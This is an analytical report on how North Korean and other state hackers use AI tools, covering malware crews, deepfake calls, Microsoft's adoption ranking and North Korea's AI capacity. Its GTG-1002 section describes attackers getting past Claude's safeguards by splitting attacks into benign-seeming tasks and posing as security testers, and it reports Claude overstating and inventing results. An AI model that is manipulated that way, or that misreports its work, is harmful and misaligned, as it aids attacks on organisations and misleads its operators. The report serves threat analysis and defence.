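The database listed 26,584 wallets from 2,726 computers. Those that the crew collected in the first three months of 2026 held up to $12 million. The Record's *North Korean hackers siphon more than $12 million from crypto users* treated this as the amount stolen, but Hutchins could not work out how much the crew had taken. Physical security devices protected many of the wallets, and the database did not include the private keys needed to spend from them. Hutchins traced money from at least 13 wallets to an address that North Korea controls. That address had received $1.1 million since 2023, perhaps partly from other operations.

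Stealing even a small part of the $12 million would make the crew worth running. If 31 people found the wallets, each person found about $130,000 worth a month. Each would need to steal only about 8 per cent of that to meet an IT worker's usual monthly quota of $10,000.

### What the crew used AI for

The crew used ChatGPT and Cursor, an AI-assisted code editor. AI wrote all the code for two new hacking tools that the crew was still testing. Hutchins could confirm this because the crew accidentally exposed some of its prompts.

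He had to judge other code by its style. AI-written code often contains long, formal comments in perfect English, and sometimes emojis, which human programmers rarely type. He found these signs in an early version of the program that loads the crew's main malware, but did not consider them conclusive. The main malware was older and its developers had disguised the code, so he could not tell whether they had used AI to write it.

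The crew also used AI heavily to create its fake companies. It generated portraits of nonexistent executives and built websites with AI design tools. This still took a lot of work, and in one case the crew registered a company in Mexico. A single suspicious applicant could expose the company and waste that work.

Some applicants asked an AI model to check the coding test, found the malware and publicly exposed the fake recruiter. Members of the crew then began asking American AI models to check their own tests, probably to find out whether the malware would go unnoticed.

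Hutchins had previously argued that AI was unlikely to make malware much easier to develop. Language models tend to reproduce well-documented techniques, the ones security software recognises best. He partly changed his mind because of HexagonalRodent, which mostly attacks individuals, many of whom have no security software on their personal computers. Even when applicants opened the test on a protected work computer, the security software did not react at first, probably because the malware looked like a programmer's normal activity.

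He also told Wired that North Korea sends many IT workers abroad but few are highly skilled, and that AI lets the weaker ones run successful campaigns, according to Infobae's *Ocho grupos de hackers de Corea del Norte usan IA para atacar* (2026). This is plausible, but the exposed database covers only a few months. Measuring the effect of AI would require comparing these results with what the same people achieved before they had AI.

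Hutchins reported the crew to both companies. Cursor replied within one business day and said in a statement that it had blocked the user and the internet addresses involved. OpenAI said a small number of accounts had asked about subjects such as password recovery and server security, which also have legitimate uses. It called this use limited and said its models had refused or redirected more openly malicious requests.

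OpenAI's answer seems to conflict with Hutchins's description of heavy AI use, but OpenAI could see only the activity on its own service. A crew that spreads its work over several products may look like a light user to each provider.

### What other AI companies and governments have reported

In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that some North Korean IT workers relied on Claude to do their jobs. An AI company can see whether a worker asks for help with one difficult problem or with everything, while an employer usually sees only the finished code.

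Hutchins recounts that Anthropic also banned several North Korean accounts before their owners had sent any prompts, because it already knew who they were. Anthropic thought they probably wanted to improve the same malware that HexagonalRodent uses.

North Korea was trying to manipulate Google's Gemini model to prepare attacks, Google warned in August, according to OKdiario's *Microsoft destapa cómo usan la IA los hackers de Corea del Norte*. Governments reached similar conclusions in the MSMT's 2025 report on hacking and IT workers, which described operators using language models for tasks including phishing, code analysis and automated laundering, according to Oramas (2025), in *North Korea Has Stolen Nearly $3B in Crypto*. The laundering is surprising, since it hardly needs AI. Some of the report's findings may repeat what private firms had already found.

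None of these companies can block a model that runs on the hackers' own computers. In August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians reported that Kimsuky, a North Korean group best known for spying, had installed AI programs on machines it controlled. TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI* described this as a way to avoid monitoring. Genians took it as a sign that Kimsuky was moving from writing deceptive messages to preparing attack tools.

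In *THE OFFLINE TURN*, the newsletter writer cyberwarrior76 considers the Genians finding credible but points out that it comes from a single firm and that news reports included a warning that nobody had independently verified it.

### Microsoft's ranking of eight groups

Microsoft probably sees more of this activity than any other company, because North Korean operators use its email, cloud and code-hosting services. It has suspended 3,000 Outlook and Hotmail accounts that North Korean IT workers created. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (29 October 2026) ranks eight North Korean groups by their use of AI.

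The scale has four stages: emerging, expanding, accelerating and operationalized. A group at the last stage uses AI throughout its work. Microsoft placed no group at the first stage. The examples in the table come mainly from the summary in IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026).

| Microsoft's name | Stage | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Jade Sleet (TraderTraitor) | Operationalized | Recruiting campaigns for three fake companies in five days in June |
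| Coral Sleet | Operationalized | A method of infecting private code repositories, very probably built with an AI coding tool |
| Jasper Sleet (IT workers) | Operationalized | CVs, interview answers and consistent personas |
| Onyx Sleet | Accelerating | More than 100 tailored PDF files to deceive South Koreans |
| Sapphire Sleet (CryptoCore) | Accelerating | Probable help with an attack on programmers in August |
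| Diamond Sleet | Accelerating | None specified, though it built fake telecom companies with tailored personas |
| Pearl Sleet | Accelerating | An AI hacking tool called ARTEX, which Onyx Sleet also uses |
| Emerald Sleet | Expanding | Possible synthetic voice and video |

The ranking is useful evidence of how widely these groups use AI, but weak evidence of how much it helps them. OKdiario noted that Microsoft did not give the number of victims or the total amount stolen, and worded nearly all its findings as probabilities. Microsoft also said it could not measure the effect of the synthetic voice and video.

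Some of the evidence that these groups used AI is the speed of their work. Microsoft thinks an AI platform very probably made Onyx Sleet's PDF files, because the group created dozens of them within minutes. But a simple program that inserts names and details into a template could do that too. The argument would be stronger if the text of the files varied in ways that a template could not produce. Microsoft also sees the pace of TraderTraitor's June campaigns as evidence of AI, but all three fake companies used similar infrastructure, so the group may have reused much of its earlier work.

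Microsoft may also underestimate groups that use AI elsewhere. The lowest-ranked group, which Microsoft calls Emerald Sleet, largely overlaps with Kimsuky, which Genians found running AI on its own machines. If Genians is right, Emerald Sleet may be one of the more advanced AI users.

### Fake video calls and the FBI's $400 million

The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026), an alert from 12 November, reports that a scheme the FBI calls FaceStealer brought in more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months. This is the largest sum publicly linked to these AI-assisted schemes. Hindustan Times' *North Korean hackers steal $400 million in crypto using fake video calls* makes clear that the money is separate from the Binance theft.

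The hackers take over someone's messaging account and invite that person's contacts to a video call on an imitation of Zoom or Teams. During the call, they play webcam footage of the account's owner, secretly recorded when they tricked that person. They then pretend there is a technical problem and persuade the target to install malware disguised as a fix. They use each new victim's video, contact list and message history for the next call.

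More recently the hackers have begun to use deepfakes, realistic videos that AI generates from public photos or footage. They mostly imitate well-known people in the cryptocurrency industry. Unlike their stolen recordings, deepfakes let the hackers impersonate people they have never hacked. The imitation doesn't have to be very good, since people expect webcam video to look poor.

But the FBI says the scheme still "overwhelmingly" relies on real recordings, and it has good evidence for this, having seized more than 900 of them. Most of the $400 million would probably have been stolen even without deepfakes. Some news coverage gave AI a larger role. The Czech broadcaster ČT24, for example, described FaceStealer as a combination of social engineering and AI tools.

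The FBI attributes the scheme to a group known by many names, including CryptoCore. The MSMT attributed about $82 million in thefts to CryptoCore from January 2024 to September 2025, or roughly $4 million a month. The FBI's total implies about $22 million a month over a period that began around May 2025. The group may have become much more successful, but the FBI may also have counted many small thefts from individuals that the MSMT could not attribute with enough certainty.

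CryptoCore now looks like a more important source of income than the MSMT's figures suggested. It has also tried to reach far more people by attacking the volunteers who maintain widely used software. Earlier in 2026 it deceived the maintainer of a major JavaScript library on a fake Teams call, and the FBI says it nearly compromised the software supply chain.

### Can investigators infer AI from skill?

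TRM Labs has argued that North Korea's largest recent thefts were so sophisticated that AI probably helped. It applied this reasoning to the Binance theft and to two thefts in April 2026, one of them from KelpDAO. The April thefts totaled almost $600 million, about nine-tenths of the stolen cryptocurrency that TRM attributed to North Korea in the first half of the year.

Park Seong-su, a researcher at the security firm Zscaler, similarly told Bloomberg that AI had made the necessary skills much easier to obtain and the operations much faster, The Straits Times reported. Ari Redbord of TRM said AI removes the limits imposed by language and by the time needed to create believable personas, according to Infobae. These are good reasons to think that AI could help, and HexagonalRodent's invented executives are an example, but they do not establish what happened in a particular theft.

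A sophisticated theft is strong evidence that a crew used AI only if the crew would probably have failed without it. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a crew used AI, and the crew would succeed 60 per cent of the time with AI and 50 per cent of the time without it. A successful theft should then raise the estimate only to about 55 per cent. If the crew would succeed just 5 per cent of the time without AI, the theft should raise the estimate to about 92 per cent.

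TraderTraitor's record suggests that the first case is closer to the truth. The group had already shown great skill in the thefts from DMM Bitcoin, WazirX and Bybit. It may have used AI in those thefts too, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, a very skilled crew that keeps practising is likely to find new techniques.

The size of a theft is even weaker evidence than its sophistication. Binance lost far more than Bybit, but it was also the larger exchange and held more that could be stolen. The public also hears mostly about successful attacks. If Binance really stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026, its records of them could be more informative than the one successful attack, because they might show whether the attacks had become more frequent or more varied.

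In the Binance theft, the hackers used the victim's internal AI tool to reach two engineers' devices. This is the only direct sign of AI in the theft, and because they reached the tool after breaking in, it is weak evidence of whether AI helped them prepare.

Better evidence would be prompts that the hackers left behind or files on their servers, like those Expel found. An AI company could also match requests from its users to code that investigators recovered after a theft. TRM and Binance may hold unpublished evidence of this kind. It is reasonable to think that TraderTraitor uses AI, but there is little public evidence that it needed AI for its largest thefts.

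AI also makes it harder to tell who carried out an attack. A model can remove the habits that investigators look for in a hacker's code and messages, and it could presumably imitate someone else's. Two unrelated crews that use the same AI coding tool may produce code with the same long comments and emojis.

Shared tools also make attacks harder to attribute. ARTEX, the hacking tool that Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet use, has also appeared in attacks by Chinese groups and in activity linked to break-ins at South Korean banks, according to IntelFusions and others. Finding ARTEX on a bank's network is therefore weak evidence of North Korean involvement. Stolen coins are harder to disguise because AI cannot change transfers already recorded on a blockchain. Attributions based on money, servers and leaked accounts should therefore be more reliable than those based on style.

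### People still direct the operations

Microsoft's October report found that people still direct North Korea's operations. At least three North Korean groups were using AI in their daily work by then, but Microsoft did not consider any of the operations fully autonomous. In March, *AI as tradecraft* (Microsoft, 2026) had similarly reported that human operators kept control of objectives, targets and decisions about when to use their tools. It also found that most malicious uses of AI involved producing text, code or media.

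ARTEX is a program that tests a company's security by attacking it. An anonymous user published it for free in July 2026. A person sets the goal and limits of the attack, and several AI agents then plan it and carry it out. Microsoft first saw the two North Korean groups using ARTEX in late October, days before publishing its ranking. South Korean media place both groups under the Reconnaissance General Bureau and call Onyx Sleet "Andariel", according to Segye Ilbo's *북한 해킹조직, AI로 한국 겨냥 피싱 문서 대량 제작*.

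In November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX, the agentic AI framework* (2026) again named both groups among the tool's users. Attacks with ARTEX can be fast. A group aligned with the Chinese state went from choosing its targets to obtaining privileged access in less than three hours, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). In another case, an agent went from searching for exposed credentials to taking data in five minutes. The published accounts do not attribute either attack to North Korea.

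ARTEX uses known techniques and makes no attempt to hide, so defenders can recognise its bursts of requests in their records. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has said that such tools "trade stealth for speed", though it warned that later ones might be quieter. The Bybit theft depended on stealth, so ARTEX seems better suited to attacking many poorly defended companies than to copying TraderTraitor's most skilled attacks.

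A ban by one AI company would do little to stop the use of ARTEX. Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026) explains that ARTEX works with almost any language model, including models altered to remove their safeguards. The original author withdrew the code in October, but other people had already copied it.

At least two North Korean groups have begun to adopt autonomous agents, using ARTEX only months after it appeared. This is compatible with Microsoft's finding, because a person still chooses the target and starts the attack. Microsoft has not reported a rogue agent in any North Korean operation.

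## The 2025 espionage campaign run with Claude Code, and how much labour agents could save North Korea

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies with little human help. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. North Korea had no known role in the campaign, but Anthropic's estimate of how much of the work the AI did allows a rough calculation of how much labour similar agents could save North Korea.

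### How the campaign worked

GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a handful of them, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

The group had built a program that split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The hackers also pretended to work for security firms that were testing a client's defences, which helped them get past the model's safety training.

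After an operator entered a target, Claude mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Once the operator approved, Claude broke in, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found by intelligence value. It mostly used free security tools. It kept notes, so an operator could resume an attack days later or pass it to a colleague.

Anthropic wrote in a shorter summary that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. They chose the target, approved the break-in, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours breaking into a network, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours copying and sorting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes.

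Anthropic concluded that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. But Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

People had also built the program before any attack began. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that this was the hardest part. He thought the same campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without it.

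### The argument over the evidence

Several security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check its claims. Kevin Beaumont pointed out that its report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other companies check whether the same hackers attacked them. He also said the techniques were all familiar and existing tools could detect them. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement "marketing guff", according to a BleepingComputer article copied in the AI Incident Database. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

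Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026) records that his colleague Logan Graham repeated the main claims to Congress under oath in December 2025 and added that most of the attempted break-ins had failed. Sworn testimony makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the campaign, but Graham relied on the company's own data, so his testimony is not an independent check.

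Anthropic corrected one mistake the day after publication. It had claimed that Claude made thousands of requests per second, when the real rate was a few per second.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up and which ones ordinary software could have done. Hackers have used automated scanners and password crackers for decades. If Claude starts a scan that a person could have started in a minute, counting the whole scan as AI's work exaggerates the labour it saved.

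Anthropic based its estimate of 80 to 90 per cent on the pace of the attacks, the number of requests and the pattern of activity. It did not explain how it converted these into a share of the work. The figure also covers only tactical work, not the work of building the program. It is therefore safer to treat it as a generous estimate of the labour saved.

Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could have used a private one. She suggested they wanted the publicity. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the work than the models they had.

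Using Claude exposed the campaign to Anthropic, which noticed it within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, according to Graham. The Binance theft took about four months from the first infected computer to the first stolen coin. A crew that relied on one American AI company for a theft that long would probably have lost its accounts well before stealing anything.

### What agents can do now

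Other hackers have since copied GTG-1002's approach. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that every class of attacker the company had investigated was using similar methods, and that free programs now provide much of what GTG-1002 had to build. None of the report's cyber case studies involves a North Korean group.

In one case, a single French-speaking activist attacked 42 organisations and got into at least 14. In another, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used agents to search network equipment for unknown flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so a typical attacker probably does worse. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

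These cases suggest that an attacker's skill matters less than it used to. After studying 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, Anthropic also questioned whether technical sophistication is a good measure of how dangerous an attacker is. This may matter more for North Korea's thousands of ordinary hackers than for its few best ones.

Agents may be especially well suited to robbing decentralised finance services, which offer lending and trading through smart contracts. An agent that finds a flaw in a contract can sometimes take the money without deceiving anyone. Anthropic tested this in simulation and reported in December 2025 that agents could have carried out more than half of that year's blockchain exploits on their own, according to Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink*.

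The amount that agents could steal in this research had been doubling every 1.3 months, or growing about 600-fold a year. That growth cannot last long in a sector that holds $130 billion. The comparison with real thefts also used contracts that someone had already robbed, so each one had a flaw. An agent searching contracts that nobody has robbed would often find nothing worth stealing.

In April 2026, two engineers at the venture capital firm a16z published a more mixed result. Their AI, which had studied past thefts, always found the flaw but could not fully design a profitable theft. They ran the test before Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it initially gave only to selected companies because of its hacking ability. Newer agents would probably do better.

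### How many hackers North Korea has

Most estimates of North Korea's hacking workforce come from South Korea. In January 2015 South Korea's defence ministry doubled its estimate from 3,000 to 6,000, according to the news report *South Korea* (2015). A US Army manual later gave a figure of more than 6,000, according to NK News' *More than 6,000 hackers are working for North Korea worldwide, report says*. The security company Recorded Future (2023) found estimates ranging from 1,800 in 2017 to 7,000 in 2019.

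South Korea's intelligence service counted 6,800 North Korean hackers in 2022 and 8,400 in 2024, according to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. *N. Korea's 8,400-strong hacking group escalates attacks on S. Korea* (The Korea Times, 2024) reports that South Korea's Cyber Operations Command also told parliament there were about 8,400. The two agencies may well share the same information, so the second figure adds little evidence.

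These estimates probably count different people, since some may include support staff or IT workers and others only hackers. They are therefore not a reliable trend, and the workforce probably did not shrink from 6,000 to 1,800 in two years and then nearly quadruple in the next two. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team gives no total but thinks more people work for the cyber programme than ever before.

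The state sends its top 100 computer science students to Kim Il Sung National Defense University to train as hackers, according to Recorded Future. Those who excel then study in China and Russia, where they can use servers and network equipment that sanctions make scarce at home. Moranbong University in Pyongyang also sends talented graduates, many from well-connected families, to the Reconnaissance General Bureau.

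If 100 students a year take the elite route and each works for 20 years, that route supplies about 2,000 people. Most of a workforce of 8,400 must therefore have trained in other ways, and many of them are probably much less skilled.

### Why the best crew may be so small

Experts told Bloomberg that TraderTraitor might have only a dozen or so members, but they did not explain why it would be so small. One likely reason is that few people can work unnoticed inside a company's network for weeks. The state probably also trusts very few people with the private keys to stolen coins, because anyone who holds them could defect and take the coins.

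A large crew may also be unnecessary. Only a few exchanges hold more than $1 billion, and TraderTraitor can spend months on each one.

The estimate may also leave out people who support the group. TraderTraitor belongs to the 110 Research Institute, which probably has more cyber staff than any other part of the Bureau. Other staff at the institute may write the group's malware, run its servers or launder its money.

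If TraderTraitor really has 12 members, the $2.58 billion it stole from January 2024 to September 2025 comes to $215 million per member, or about $120 million a year each. An IT worker who earns $10,000 a month brings in $120,000 a year, a thousandth as much. Saving labour costs therefore hardly matters to TraderTraitor. Agents would help it if they let the same few people attempt more thefts or succeed more often.

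### How much more each person could do

Suppose an operation takes people 100 hours and agents take over 80 of them. People still work the other 20, so they can run five operations in the time one used to take. If agents take over 90 hours, people can run ten. In general, if agents do a share *a* of the work, output per person can rise to at most 1/(1 − *a*) times its original level.

This limit assumes that nobody has to check the agents' work, but GTG-1002's operators had to, because Claude invented some of its results. The table shows what happens if checking takes a tenth of the time people would need to do the work themselves.

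| Share of the work that agents do | Most output per person, without checking | With checking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 3.6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 6.9 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times |

With this much checking, output per person could rise at most tenfold, even if agents did everything else. An agent that made fewer mistakes might therefore save more labour than one that could do slightly more tasks.

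Klein's estimate that GTG-1002 would otherwise have needed about ten people matches the top of the range that excludes checking. The timings Anthropic published suggest a larger gain, at which one operator could supervise 18 to 30 attacks at once. But those timings leave out the work of building the program and choosing targets, and an hour of Claude's work does not necessarily replace an hour of a person's.

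These figures also cover only labour. Output would rise fivefold or tenfold only if the state could get that much more of everything else it needs.

### IT work

Agents could do much of an IT worker's programming, but he also has to find jobs and deal with employers. For example, a worker might spend 28 hours a week programming and 12 on applications, calls and messages. If agents did 90 per cent of the programming, the job would take him 14.8 hours a week, and he could hold 2.7 jobs instead of one. His income would rise from $10,000 a month to about $27,000. He could gain more if AI also wrote his applications and messages, which some workers already use it for.

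More jobs would require more identities and more helpers. An operation five times as large as Christina Chapman's in Arizona would need about 1,500 employers and, at the same rate, 340 stolen identities. Hundreds more laptops in one house would be hard to hide. North Korea could recruit more people to host the laptops, but each one might talk to the police.

Agents could also let more people do IT work. In August 2025 Anthropic said that AI had eliminated the need to train workers before they could get technical jobs. It found that people who could not write basic code or professional English were passing interviews and keeping their jobs, as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic admits hackers have weaponized its tools*.

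This could be worth more to North Korea than making its best programmers faster. The state already has tens of thousands of labourers abroad, and those in Russia earn about $7,500 a year on average. A labourer who earned a quarter of an IT worker's usual pay would bring in four times that average.

But "eliminated" is probably too strong. A worker who can't program will struggle to notice when the AI is wrong, and he may lose his job if the AI company closes his account. The state would also have to give many more people access to the internet and find enough minders to watch them.

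### Large thefts

TraderTraitor would soon run short of rich targets. Apart from DMM Bitcoin, WazirX and Bybit, its thefts up to September 2025 brought in only about $580 million. If agents let it carry out ten times as many of these smaller thefts but no more of the large ones, its total would triple to about $7.8 billion, but it would have to run far more operations.

Successful thefts can also reduce what is left to steal. In April 2026 hackers used most of the money stolen from KelpDAO as collateral for loans on Aave, the largest decentralised lending service. Other customers feared that the collateral was worthless and withdrew about $9 billion from Aave in two days. When a service holds less money, thieves can steal less from it and launder less through it.

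The hackers who took more than $280 million from the trading platform Drift, also in April, spent months posing as a trading firm and getting to know its contributors. An agent can write a message in seconds, but it cannot easily shorten the time people take to trust a new business partner. It could, however, keep up many such relationships at once.

Crews that already approach large numbers of people could use agents this way. CryptoCore approached more than 1,200 people in 2024, and in early 2025 it wrote to more than 250 others from the email account of an Indian chief executive. The MSMT counted $33.5 million in thefts by the group up to the end of May 2025, or about $23,000 for each person contacted. Ten times as many approaches with the same return per person would bring in $335 million, though the return would probably fall as more people recognised the trick. The true return may be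 higher, since the FBI later put the proceeds of the group's fake video calls at more than $400 million.

Successes would not rise in proportion to the number of attempts on the same company either. Ten times as many attacks on Binance would produce ten successes instead of one only if Binance learned nothing from the failed attacks and still had money worth stealing after the first theft.

Even if the hackers found enough targets, they would still depend on brokers to buy what they stole. TraderTraitor took about $123 million a month from January 2024 to September 2025. Five times that would be more than $600 million a month, about three times as much as North Korea apparently sold per month after the Bybit theft.

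A shortage of skilled labour therefore seems to limit what North Korea can do inside victims' networks, where a few more successes could be worth billions. After those, it would be short of rich targets and willing buyers rather than labour.

### When employers and defenders use agents too

These calculations assume that foreign companies keep paying the same for programming. But an agent that lets a North Korean do the work of five programmers can do the same for legitimate programmers, and employers may hire fewer people or pay them less. If the price of a given piece of work fell by 80 per cent, a worker who produced five times as much would earn what he earns today. If he produced 2.7 times as much, a fall of 63 per cent would cancel his gain.

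Cheap freelance work is probably the most likely to be lost to AI agents. The North Korean team in Dandong that charges $5,000 for a gambling website may lose customers who can get an agent to build one. Companies may still want people to attend meetings and take responsibility for the work, but both are hard for someone who has to hide his face and location.

There is little evidence yet that AI has reduced North Korea's income from IT work. The MSMT estimated that this income fell slightly in 2024, but the range of its estimate is far too wide to establish a small change or its cause. At first, AI may well help the workers more than it hurts them, because they can collect a full salary from an employer who does not know that an inexpensive agent is doing most of the job. That advantage should shrink as employers learn what the same agent can do for them.

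Defenders can use agents too. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data from the GTG-1002 case. Developers can use agents to search a smart contract for flaws before it holds any money to steal, but a thief can still succeed if the developers miss a single serious flaw.

Agents can also help attackers recover from detection. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described a Russian espionage group whose agents rebuilt its malware whenever security software flagged it. Nick Carlsen of TRM Labs told Bloomberg that defence alone would never stop North Korean hackers who use AI. He wants someone to hack them and take the stolen coins back.

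Some useful defences need little or no AI. One investor in cryptocurrency companies has called for circuit breakers, which pause or limit unusually large transactions. A breaker that the hackers could not switch off would have given Binance more than 20 minutes to respond. AI could help earlier, when a fake recruiter sends an employee a coding test. Any company could have its employees ask an AI model to check the test before running it, as some of HexagonalRodent's targets did.

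## Research Center 227 and the AI that North Korea could build or copy

A crew that relies on a foreign AI company can lose access to its tools in a day, so North Korea has good reason to want AI that no outsider can switch off. In March 2025 the news site Daily NK, citing one unnamed person, reported that the Reconnaissance General Bureau was setting up a centre for AI-assisted hacking called Research Center 227. Better evidence about North Korea's published research, its chips and its first public chatbot suggests that the country can adapt foreign models but probably can't train a leading one.

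### One source for Research Center 227

According to Daily NK, which relies on contacts inside North Korea, Kim Jong Un ordered the centre in late February 2025 and work on it began on 9 March. The Bureau planned to start with about 90 outstanding graduates in software development, automation or information security. They would write programs for the hackers abroad rather than carry out attacks themselves, and the centre would run around the clock to respond to what those hackers sent back.

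Daily NK lists the centre's tasks as defeating network defences, developing AI-based ways to steal information, hacking financial assets, and automating information collection and analysis. The centre doesn't need to train its own model for any of this, because existing models can already write code and sort stolen files.

Many outlets repeated the story, sometimes with more confidence than the original. TechRadar's *North Korea unveils new military unit targeting AI attacks* described the centre as established, and SC Media's *North Korea launches hacking hub focused on artificial intelligence* described it as open. Both credit Daily NK, but Daily NK had written that the Bureau was still choosing staff. A year later, 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) mentioned the centre only with the words "reporting suggests". These accounts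 therefore count as one source, and there seems to be no independent public confirmation that the centre opened.

The story is plausible, since the Bureau already has research institutes and its hackers use AI. But someone inventing a North Korean AI unit would probably invent one much like this. The report gives a date and a district of Pyongyang, which should help in checking it, but a satellite image would not reveal 90 programmers, who could work in any office building. Even if every detail is right, 90 people are about 1 per cent of the 8,400 hackers that South Korea counts. What they could achieve would depend on their skills and the computers they had.

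### Research, foreign study and a chatbot

North Korean researchers publish little on AI abroad. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) found 161 papers from 2017 to 2023 that might involve AI, which put North Korea 145th among 160 countries. China published about 860,000. North Korea's count could be too low because the database leaves out North Korean journals that often carry AI papers, or too high because the search terms include statistical methods with many other uses.

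About 70 of the 161 papers had Chinese co-authors, even though the Security Council banned scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea in November 2016. One North Korean author, Ryongho Jon, earned his doctorate at Northeastern University in China. In 2017 he, a professor from that university and a researcher in Detroit published a paper on controlling the motors of industrial robots. 38 North points out that this project may have ended before the ban. Researchers keep what they learned during a doctorate even if sanctions stop further joint papers.

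Some of the work is military. 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) describes a 2022 North Korean study that trained a program to fight simulated battles through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. The program earned rewards for winning, hitting the enemy with a high proportion of its shells, and surviving a long time. It is a simple agent, far less capable than one that could navigate a company's network.

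A researcher with the same name as the study's lead author later published on transfer learning, which adapts an existing model to a new task. This takes much less data and computing power than training one from scratch, so it may be the more useful skill for a country under sanctions.

Choi Hyun-kyu, a specialist in North Korean science at a South Korean state institute, thinks the country already works this way. He calls it a "resource-constrained fast follower" that imports open models and tunes them heavily, according to 머니투데이's *세계대회 휩쓸었던 PC바둑 개발자도 있다...북한 AI 기술에 '깜짝'* (2026). In 2025 a team at Kim Il Sung University published a paper that analysed the structure of ChatGPT and Meta's Llama models and claimed to make training more efficient. Choi rates the researchers' mathematics highly but warns that North Korea's performance claims need verification. The university's AI institute taught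 students about ChatGPT in early 2025, but The Korea Times (2025) could not establish whether the researchers were able to use it.

In October 2026 the university and a Pyongyang software company exhibited a chatbot called Fountain of Wisdom, which answers questions about science and technology in Korean and English. A banner beside it advertised a generative model of "our style", a phrase that usually means something North Korea developed itself. 38 North thinks the chatbot more likely runs on a foreign open-weight model such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, according to Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026). Exame's *Coreia do Norte apresenta chatbot que proíbe perguntas sobre política* (2026) stresses that this is an informed guess, because the developers did not disclose the model or the hardware.

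New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom* reports that the chatbot tells users not to ask political or "uncultured" questions. This slightly supports the guess, because a general foreign model would need such a warning and one trained only on approved scientific texts hardly would.

### Old chips

North Korean papers sometimes name the equipment the researchers used. The Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a South Korean think tank, examined papers from 2023 to 2026 and found mentions of Nvidia's Tesla P100 and GeForce RTX 2070 graphics processors and a Qualcomm chip designed for phones. All three came out between 2016 and 2018. INSS concluded that North Korea can build systems for particular tasks, such as recognising faces or imitating voices, and has at least the servers of an ordinary research institute. According to Segye Ilbo, INSS suggested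 in an earlier report that such chips arrive through a network centred on China that also uses shipping and finance in Southeast Asia.

The memory on these chips limits which models they can run. A compressed model may need about half a byte for each parameter, so one with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on an RTX 2070, which has 8 gigabytes. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, the combined memory of 25 such cards, and would run slowly if split across them. North Korea could run a small model on the hardware mentioned in its papers, but not a large one at a useful speed.

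Kim Sang-bae argues in *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence* that the country cannot train a leading model because it lacks advanced chips, data and electricity. He is probably right, and money alone would not quickly change this, since a large data centre needs thousands of export-controlled chips and a steady supply of power.

But university papers may understate the country's computing hardware. Authors have no reason to mention smuggled chips that would embarrass the supplier, and the Bureau may have better machines than the universities. Its teams in China could also use hardware there. An agent that attacks foreign companies needs a foreign internet connection anyway, so running it from Pyongyang has little advantage.

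### Three ways to get an agent

The cheapest way for North Korea to get AI agents is to open accounts with foreign AI companies under false names. A subscription usually costs tens or hundreds of dollars a month, compared with the $10,000 that an IT worker is supposed to earn. North Korea already has people skilled at obtaining false identities and paying through intermediaries. But the AI company sees every request and can end the service at any time. OpenAI banned accounts linked to North Korea in February 2025, according to Exame, and Anthropic announced similar bans that August. A crew can open new accounts after a ban, but it may lose its agents in the middle of an operation.

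North Korea could instead download an open-weight model for free and pay only to run it. If a rented server with enough memory for a large model costs $25 an hour, running it all month would cost $18,000. That is less than two IT workers are supposed to earn in a month, and several operators could share the server. A thousandth of the roughly $3.5 billion in Binance proceeds that nobody froze would rent 16 such servers for a year.

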